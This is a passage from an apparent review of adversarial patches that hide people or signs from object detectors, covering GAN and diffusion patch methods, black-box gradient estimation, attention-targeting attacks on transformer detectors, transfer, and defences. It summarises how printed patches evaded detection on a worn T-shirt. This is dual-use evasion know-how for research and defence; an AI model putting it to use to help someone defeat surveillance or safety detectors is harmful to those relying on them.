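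Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, used a black square as their control. They tested YOLOv3 on COCO images, pasting one patch at a fixed position in each image instead of one on every person. A daisy patch made with Hu and colleagues' method reduced mAP from 43.8 to 3.8, and the black square reduced it to 4.2. The difference was clearer in AP for people, which was 80.3 with no patch, 55.2 with the black square, 40.4 with the daisy and 28.4 with an unconstrained patch. The test set had only 45 images and the daisy was designed to be worn, so these results are weak evidence about the daisy's strength, but better evidence that covering part of an image can by itself cause a large fall in mAP.

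### Size, movement and printed shirts

In a separate test on YOLOv4-tiny, Hu and colleagues found that AP fell as patches grew, from 95 with patches at 5% of the person's box to 75 at 10%, 37 at 15%, 17 at 20% and 1.6 at 30%. The main table gives 8.67 for the default size of 20%, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. It also reports no grey-square results at the other sizes, so part of the drop in AP may come from hiding more of the person.

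Training for varied conditions mostly failed. Hu and colleagues tried rotation, shifts, creases, occlusion and blur during training, one at a time and all together. When they applied all of them at test time, the detector's AP was 60.44 with a patch trained on all of them and 63.37 with a patch trained on none. They suspect that the generator's latent space is too limited to contain a picture that works under every change. In-plane rotation was the exception in the main paper, where training with it lowered AP under rotation from 13.42 to 10.16. Over three starting vectors, however, the averages are 19.16 without it and 17.46 with it, with standard deviations of 4 to 6, so this gain could be chance.

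For the physical test, the researchers printed a 30-by-40-cm patch on a T-shirt and filmed its wearer about two metres from the camera, next to a person in an ordinary shirt. YOLOv4-tiny detected the person in the ordinary shirt in every frame. It detected the patch wearer in 23.80% of frames in a laboratory, 24.49% in a living room, 38.46% in a hallway, 44.33% on a balcony and 43.14% on grass. The attack was weaker in further videos described in the supplement, where recall for a wearer facing the camera was 39% indoors and 51% outdoors. When the wearer turned, recall outdoors rose to 82%. The average detection probability for a wearer facing the camera was close to the threshold of 0.5 in both settings, so the detector could have found the wearer much more often with a slightly lower threshold. None of the tests included the best control, a shirt with an ordinary picture of a dog.

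### Whether a natural look costs strength

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys of 24 people each, asking which pictures looked natural. In the first, two of their patches received votes from 66.7% and 75% of participants, compared with 8.3% for a patch by Thys and colleagues. In the second, 62.5% voted for one of their dog patches and 100% for a photograph of a real dog.

They argue that a patch inevitably becomes weaker as it is made to look more natural. A patch works by triggering responses that the detector's developers never intended, but training on large datasets has already taught the detector to ignore most variation that occurs in real scenes. The more natural a patch becomes, the closer it gets to what the detector ignores. As evidence, they made five patches whose latent vectors differed in the size of their largest coordinate and asked ten people to rank them by naturalness. The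 patches ranked as less natural were stronger.

Their main table partly supports this. The unconstrained patch beats the best white-box natural patch on all six detectors, by 1 to 12 points. In principle, a constraint can never help an attacker who searches perfectly, because an unconstrained search also includes every natural picture. But runs from different starting vectors differ by about 9 points, nearly as much as the largest gap between the two patches, so in a comparison of five patches a lucky run can easily look like an effect of naturalness. The choice of picture also matters. A peacock patch trained on YOLOv4-tiny left an AP of 25.16, about three times as much as the dog patch. An odd-looking patch isn't necessarily strong, either. UPC scored only 18% for naturalness in the survey by Guesmi and colleagues, yet it does no better than a grey patch on Faster R-CNN, the detector it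 was trained against.

*MVPatch* (2023) provides a more direct test because it varied the weight of naturalness within a single method. Increasing this weight raised a naturalness score from 35.59 to 81.01, while mAP under attack rose from 32.30 to 39.69. The patch looked much more natural but was only about 7 mAP points weaker. The paper also includes plain grey and random-noise controls.

### Black-box search and diffusion models

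Hu and colleagues needed the detector's gradients. Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, searched BigGAN's latent space using only the detector's outputs. At each step they add *n* random vectors $\epsilon_i$, scaled by σ, to the current latent vector, generate a patch from each result, and estimate the gradient from the losses:

$$\tilde{\nabla}_z L = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

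The sum gives more weight to directions that raise the loss, and the search then moves the opposite way. The search is feasible because it covers 120 numbers instead of almost 200,000 pixel values. Without a limit, the pictures became abstract, so Lapid and colleagues set the limit τ to 10, still far outside the normal range, and added a loss from an image classifier to keep the picture in its class. They allowed 110,000 queries and needed the detector's confidence scores, which many deployed systems do not provide.

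Their best patches reduced AP to 16.3 on YOLOv4-tiny and 28.6 on YOLOv5s, compared with 14.5 and 36.1 for the white-box method of Hu and colleagues. On a small version of DETR, a transformer-based detector, their patches reduced AP to 57.3, compared with 86.6 for the white-box method. This gap suggests that the white-box attack, which they ran with its default settings, was badly tuned for DETR. They did not test a plain patch, but random search over pixels reduced AP to 79.6 on YOLOv4-tiny, which gives a rough idea of the effect of a noisy square. They ran all the tests digitally.

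Other researchers replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture from a text prompt. Each training step added noise to the picture, up to about the halfway level, and removed it under the same prompt. The result was then pasted on people, and the picture was updated with a loss like that of Hu and colleagues. Each round of denoising pulls the patch back towards a plausible image.

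They had the most informative control of all these papers, the same kind of generated picture without adversarial training. This control left an average score of 66.21 over nine detectors, compared with 72.78 for random noise. On YOLOv4-tiny, the optimised patch left a score of 8.45, while the control left 63.84. The control's score was about the same as that of Hu and colleagues' grey square, which fits their claim that detectors ignore natural content. On Faster R-CNN, patches trained on YOLO models left scores 7 to 16 points below the control's, but only 1 to 10 points below the grey square's.

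In a survey, 114 people judged the diffusion patches natural in 69% of votes, compared with 14% for Hu and colleagues' patches. The two kinds were almost equally effective against YOLOv4-tiny, so a better generator can make patches look more natural with little or no loss of effectiveness. Removing the text prompt during optimisation spoiled the image and lowered the detector's AP only from 8.45 to 8.21, while a natural-looking car patch lowered it to 7.75.

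Guesmi and colleagues optimised the pixels directly, without a generator, and added a penalty for differing from a chosen artwork. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, trained a diffusion model on cats and penalised latent noise whose mean and variance differed from those of a standard normal distribution. This is a much tighter constraint than a limit of 50. In their physical tests, the detector labelled the patch as a cat.

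| Method | Source of the picture | AP on YOLOv4-tiny | Plain or unoptimised control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GAN | 8.67 | Grey, white, noise |
| Lapid and colleagues | GAN, black-box | 16.3 | None |
| Lin and colleagues | Diffusion model | 8.45 | Noise, unoptimised picture |
| Guesmi and colleagues | Chosen artwork | 8.81 | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Diffusion model | 15.48 | None |

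Patch sizes and training conditions differ, so small gaps in the table mean little. Some of the published figures are also unreliable. In Guesmi and colleagues' transfer table, the four values for the YOLOv3-tiny patch are identical to four in Hu and colleagues' row for YOLOv3, but with the full and tiny detectors swapped. This looks like a copying error. Chen and colleagues give both 19.34 and 26.34 for the same result on YOLOv4.

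Naturalness scores are even harder to compare. Patches by Hu and colleagues scored 14% in a survey by Lin and colleagues, 48% in one by Guesmi and colleagues, and 60% in one by Lapid and colleagues. In the last survey, scores for individual patches ranged from 25% to 100%. Each team surveyed people about its own patches and its rivals', and chose which pictures to show. Participants judged the pictures themselves, so the surveys didn't test whether people would notice a patch on a stranger's shirt.

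More recent methods give the attacker more choice over the design. *BadPatch* (Wang, Ma and Jiang, 2025) lets users supply the picture. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), the method finds inputs from which a diffusion model can reproduce that picture, then alters the latent image within a mask. *Diff-NAT*, a 2026 conference paper by Yan, Zou and colleagues, reviews earlier methods and concludes that naturalness constraints still weaken attacks by narrowing the search. It proposes optimising the class that guides the diffusion model.

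In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) covered whole garments instead of using a single patch. Their camouflage pattern is made of small tiles that the optimiser can change and rearrange separately. They tested the clothing at various distances and angles, including the viewpoint changes that made the dog shirt fail. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) puts more emphasis on attack strength, targeting confidence scores, box positions and non-maximum suppression together. It includes a loss that blends the patch with clothing textures, but the patch's designers acknowledge that it could still look more natural and suggest disguising it as a common pattern.

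## How detector design and defences affect vulnerability

A patch that works well against one detector may barely affect another. Several of the natural patches by Hu and colleagues affected Faster R-CNN no more than a grey square did, but the printed fabrication patches photographed by Braunegg and colleagues worked better on Faster R-CNN than on two one-stage detectors. Such differences may be due to the detectors' designs or to how well each attack suited its target.

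### What a patch attacks in each design

One-stage detectors are the most direct target, because lowering the objectness of all the boxes around a person is enough to hide that person. Some newer models, including YOLOv10, have no objectness score. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) attacked YOLOv10 by lowering its confidence in the class "person" instead.

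A two-stage detector can miss an object at either stage. The object's region may have too little objectness to reach the classifier, or the classifier may label it as background. Keeping a region from the classifier can be hard because Faster R-CNN ranks its proposals by objectness and passes on up to 300 of them. In a scene with few objects, a region can lose much of its objectness and still rank in the top 300, and the second stage then scores it afresh. This may be one reason patches trained to lower objectness in YOLO often transfer poorly to Faster R-CNN.

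Both designs also use context from outside the box, which is how Lee and Kolter could hide objects that their patch did not touch. Each position in a network's feature map depends on a window of pixels, called its receptive field. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, give the largest number of positions that a patch can affect along one side of the map:

$$\left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

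Here *p* is the width of the patch, *r* the width of the receptive field and *s* the distance in pixels between neighbouring receptive fields. In the VGG-16 version of Faster R-CNN, *r* is 228 and *s* is 16. A 40-pixel patch can therefore affect up to 17 positions across and 17 down, or 289 of the roughly 2,400 positions in an image of 1000 by 600 pixels. If the receptive field were 33 pixels wide, the patch could affect at most 25. But smaller receptive fields also contain less of each object, and Xiang and Mittal note that a leading patch-resistant classifier that uses them lost over 20% of its accuracy on clean images.

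Transformer detectors such as DETR can combine information from the whole image at every layer. They represent the image as a set of tokens, each with a query, a key and a value, and mix the tokens through attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ measures how well each query matches each key, and *d* is the length of these vectors. The softmax function turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and each token's output is the weighted sum of all the values.

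Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, explain how a patch can exploit a detector's attention mechanism. In trained models, queries and keys often form two separate clusters. If the patch moves its key towards the cluster of queries, that key becomes the best match for most of them. Most tokens then take their information from the patch, and because the attention weights add up to 1, less comes from the real objects.

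Ordinary gradient attacks on transformer detectors mostly change the information in the patch's token and do little to increase the attention it receives. This is because softmax has very small gradients when a few weights dominate. In most layers that Lovisotto and colleagues measured, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than through the values. They added a loss that directly increases the match between the queries and the patch's key before softmax. With full access to the model and a patch at a fixed position, they reduced DETR's mAP on COCO to below 3.

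### Eleven detectors under the same attacks

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 13 attacks, 11 detectors and 11 defences. For the hiding attacks, they trained patches on each detector with full access to it and pasted a patch on every person in images from INRIA and COCO. The table shows AP for detecting people when no defence is used. The clean scores come from the paper's supplement.

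| Detector | Design | No patch | Patch | Share of AP kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | Transformer | 92.23 | 4.56 | 5 |
| CenterNet | One-stage | 92.10 | 14.66 | 16 |
| SSD | One-stage | 81.28 | 16.59 | 20 |
| YOLOv2 | One-stage | 82.19 | 21.73 | 26 |
| RetinaNet | One-stage | 96.03 | 25.84 | 27 |
| YOLOv3 | One-stage | 96.87 | 28.40 | 29 |
| Mask R-CNN | Two-stage | 97.20 | 28.89 | 30 |
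| YOLOv4 | One-stage | 94.36 | 39.97 | 42 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 96.92 | 46.37 | 48 |
| YOLOv5 | One-stage | 94.90 | 46.03 | 49 |
| YOLOv7 | One-stage | 95.58 | 65.14 | 68 |

Accuracy on clean images explains little of the spread. SSD and YOLOv2 start about 10 or 11 points below the next-lowest detector, but correcting for this changes the ranking only by swapping YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. The number of stages is also a poor predictor of vulnerability. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN are closely related and almost equally accurate on clean images, yet they are 17 points apart under attack, and the one-stage detectors range from 15 to 65.

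Each YOLO version in the table withstood the patches better than the one before. Later versions may be more robust, but researchers developed several of these attacks on early YOLO models, so the settings may suit those models best. Eight of the 13 attacks cover all 11 detectors. The other five target YOLOv2, YOLOv3 or both, so the averages for these two models may include patches that no other detector faced. There is also no grey-square control to show how much AP each detector loses merely because a patch covers part of each person.

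The transformer's collapse does not show that attention was the cause, since none of the attacks explicitly targeted attention. It is also slightly unclear which model was tested, because Zheng and colleagues call it "DDETR", which normally means Deformable DETR, but cite the original DETR paper. Deformable DETR replaces most of the dot-product attention over the image with attention to a few sampled points, so the attack by Lovisotto and colleagues would not apply to it in the same way.

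In a second white-box comparison, a transformer was again the most vulnerable detector. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack by Thys and colleagues on INRIA images. The attack reduced AP to 2.4 for the transformer DN-DETR, 37.3 for Faster R-CNN and 53.9 for FCOS, a one-stage detector. All three scored below 3 when adversarial patterns covered most of a person's clothing.

### Conflicting results on transformers

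*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite ranking for its attack, PatchBandit. PatchBandit uses only the detector's output scores and makes a new patch for each image. At each step it chooses a location, tries random changes to the patch's pixels and moves towards those that lower the score of the image's most confidently detected class. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch. The attack succeeds if that class's score falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less. The table shows success rates in per cent, including for YOLOS, a vision-transformer detector.

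| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive size | 77.5 | 89.7 | 59.1 |
| Fixed, 14.8% of the image | 71.1 | 79.6 | 55.4 |
| Fixed, 3.7% of the image | 48.2 | 66.2 | 36.0 |

Patch size can't explain why YOLOS does best in this study, because the detectors rank in the same order at both fixed sizes. It could still contribute to the conflict with the results of Zheng and colleagues, who put a patch on every person, while PatchBandit uses one patch per image.

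The success criteria differ more. PatchBandit succeeds if the detector confidently labels a boat as a cat. It may also succeed because the patch covers a small object, and there is no control for this. For Faster R-CNN, if 89.7% of images showed a drop of at least 0.25 and the rest showed no rise, the average drop would be at least 0.22, but the paper reports 0.075. It also gives the median number of queries for YOLOv5 as 1,079 in one table and 49 in another. The high success rate on Faster R-CNN is therefore weak evidence that two-stage detectors are especially vulnerable.

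The attacker's level of access is a more promising explanation. With full access, attackers almost disabled Deformable DETR and DN-DETR. Using only scores, Lapid and colleagues weakened DETR much less than two YOLO models, which is consistent with PatchBandit's results. Very damaging patches may exist for a transformer but be hard to find without gradients. But no study has run the same white-box and black-box attacks on both YOLOS and Deformable DETR, so differences between the models could also explain the results.

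Another transformer did comparatively well in a white-box test on road signs, so access is not the whole explanation. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built a benchmark of 14,651 signs in real street photographs. They estimated each sign's perspective and lighting to render a digital patch as it would appear in the scene. They compared Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLOF and the transformer DINO, using one patch for each class of sign. Each cell shows the percentage of signs missed or mislabelled, followed by mAP.

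| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 / 72.9 | 18.5 / 54.8 | 14.1 / 68.2 |
| 10 by 10 inches | 15.4 / 59.4 | 33.7 / 43.5 | 32.0 / 60.4 |
| 10 by 20 inches | 22.4 / 46.5 | 42.7 / 36.6 | 35.4 / 52.6 |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 50.0 / 18.2 | 72.8 / 19.4 | 62.8 / 39.5 |

With the largest patches, DINO lost 29 mAP points and Faster R-CNN lost 55, but DINO missed a higher percentage of signs, so which detector is more robust depends on the measure. The percentage of missed signs depends on a fixed confidence threshold, while mAP covers many thresholds. DINO may therefore have detected many of the signs, but with confidence scores too low to count at that fixed threshold.

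These tests used DPatch with an optimiser that keeps pixels within a valid range. Lee and Kolter had found DPatch weak under that restriction, but Hingun and colleagues found no significant difference between DPatch and an attack by Eykholt and colleagues. Hingun's group trained each patch on only five images, which may also have limited its strength.

Patches succeeded much less often on realistically rendered signs than on synthetic ones. In a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 sign classes, the smallest patch succeeded on 39.2% of realistic signs with Faster R-CNN, 38.9% with YOLOF and 28.0% with DINO. On synthetic signs, the rates were 73.1%, 88.6% and 56.9%. Lighting mattered more than perspective. Without the lighting adjustment, the patches lowered mAP by 15 points more than with it on Faster R-CNN and 17 points more on YOLOF.

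### Transfer between detectors

DPatch's claim that patches transfer to any detector holds only for some combinations. The 2026 attack TriPatch, from *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, transferred much better to Faster R-CNN than the natural patches by Hu and colleagues. On INRIA, TriPatch patches trained on seven YOLO models left Faster R-CNN with AP between 32 and 44, compared with 28.40 for one trained on Faster R-CNN itself. For YOLOv2, AP was below 1.2 whichever detector the patch was trained on, so the choice of target mattered more than the choice of training model. (The paper's table and text disagree on which detectors are the targets. These figures follow the text, which fits the values better.)

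The evaluation included no plain-patch control and no transformer-based detectors. Several scores for rival attacks are identical to those in Hu and colleagues' table, so the comparison probably mixes different test conditions.

Fabrication patches can transfer poorly too. Zheng and colleagues used YOLOv2 to recreate the attack by Zhao and colleagues, with "person" as the false object. A higher AP for the invented people means a stronger attack, and the supplement reports 35.43 on YOLOv2, 10.59 on Faster R-CNN and 1.78 on Mask R-CNN. In the original experiments, Mask R-CNN had detected nonexistent stop signs in more than half of the frames. The stop-sign result therefore doesn't show that Mask R-CNN is easily fooled into detecting other objects.

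### Defences

Most of the defences that Zheng and colleagues tested look for the patch and cover it before running the detector. The three best work in different ways:

- NutNet trains a network to reconstruct ordinary images but not unfamiliar patterns, and masks the areas that it reconstructs badly.
- PAD uses a general segmentation model to find regions that differ from their surroundings.
- NAPGuard is itself a detector, trained to find patches.

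Averaged over the 11 detectors, the three defences raised AP from 30.74 to 76.53, 76.12 and 75.94 respectively, recovering about three quarters of the drop from the clean average of 92.70. NutNet lowers AP on clean images by about three points, while NAPGuard has almost no effect on them. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, far too long for a car or a live camera, and it often mistook people for patches in photographs of printed patches. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, so locating the patch precisely is not enough.

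Natural patches were harder to remove. Zheng and colleagues argue that this was because their overall data distribution differs from that of the patches that defences learn to recognise. They measured the difference with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the image features that a neural network extracts from two sets of pictures. Among patches trained on Faster R-CNN, the ordinary types were 57 to 75 apart, while the natural ones were 149 to 173 from the ordinary types. Earlier researchers thought that the fine detail, or high frequencies, of natural patches more closely resembled that of ordinary scenes, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high frequencies between natural and ordinary patches.

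One ordinary patch, trained on YOLOv2, also evaded NAPGuard, but it too was far from the other ordinary patches, which supports this explanation. Retraining on a more varied collection of patches also raised AP with NAPGuard from 71.37 to 85.71 against diffusion-made patches. Results were mixed on patterns left out of the training set. For one clothing pattern, the defence SAC improved from 4.17 to 71.29, but Adyolo improved only from 18.29 to 22.36.

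The natural patches were also weaker attacks. Without any defence, AP was still 73.48 under the GAN patches and 71.23 under the diffusion patches, so a defence had far less damage to repair. These averages are hard to reconcile with the overall mean of 30.74, and probably come from a different selection of tests. PAD raised AP to 83.15 and 84.59, higher than against any of the three ordinary attacks in the same comparison. A person wearing a natural patch may therefore still be detected even when a defence improves AP only slightly.

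Attackers who know which defence a system uses can often design patches that weaken that defence. Certified defences come with a proof that no patch within stated limits can hide a given object, even if the attacker knows the defence. DetectorGuard's guarantee, for example, covers only hiding attacks that use a single patch of limited size, and the system may raise an alarm instead of locating the object.

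Adversarial training changes the detector itself by training it on attacked images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

The inner step searches for a change δ that increases the loss *L* on image *x* with true labels *y*, and the outer step adjusts the weights θ of the detector *f* to reduce that loss. In PBCAT, Li and colleagues place a patch at random within an object's box, divide it into 64 squares and keep the half where changes affect the loss most. They also add a barely visible disturbance to the whole image. The table shows AP for people before and after this training, against attackers with full access to the trained detector.

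| Detector | Patch by Thys and colleagues | Clothing texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 37.3 → 77.6 | 0.2 → 60.2 | 0.3 → 56.4 |
| FCOS | 53.9 → 58.0 | 0.0 → 55.1 | 0.1 → 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | 2.4 → 56.3 | 0.3 → 16.8 | 2.8 → 56.8 |

On clean INRIA images, the defence lowered Faster R-CNN's AP only from 96.2 to 95.4. Training Faster R-CNN with patches alone left its AP under the patch attack at 35.4, slightly below the undefended score, while adding a disturbance across the image raised it to 72.8. Part of the gain came from starting with a network already adversarially trained on image classification. Li and colleagues did not test YOLO because no such network was available for it.

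Hingun and colleagues found that adversarial training also worked well on road signs. With the smallest patch, Faster R-CNN missed 3.8% of signs after adversarial training, compared with 15.4% without it. The adversarially trained DINO did better with patches than without, missing 1.8% of signs with the smallest patch and 9.4% with none. Hingun and colleagues suspect it overfitted to the patches. Bayer and colleagues describe how this could happen. If too many objects carry patches during training, the detector may treat the patch as part of the object.

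In their own experiments, they tested what happens when the attacker responds. They trained a patch against YOLOv10, retrained the detector on images with that patch, trained a new patch against the retrained detector, and repeated the cycle for several rounds. They measured AP on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over stricter overlap thresholds than the 0.5 used above. The original detector scored 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with grey patches.

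In the simplest version, with one new patch per round and no reuse of earlier ones, AP under attack averaged 0.10 below the grey-patch score. Detectors retrained on all earlier patches resisted new patches better but still scored below the grey-patch score. Bayer and colleagues caution that they used larger patches in training than in testing, and that other settings might produce stronger patches. They couldn't tell whether further rounds would eventually favour the attacker or the defender, since each patch took about three and a half hours to optimise.
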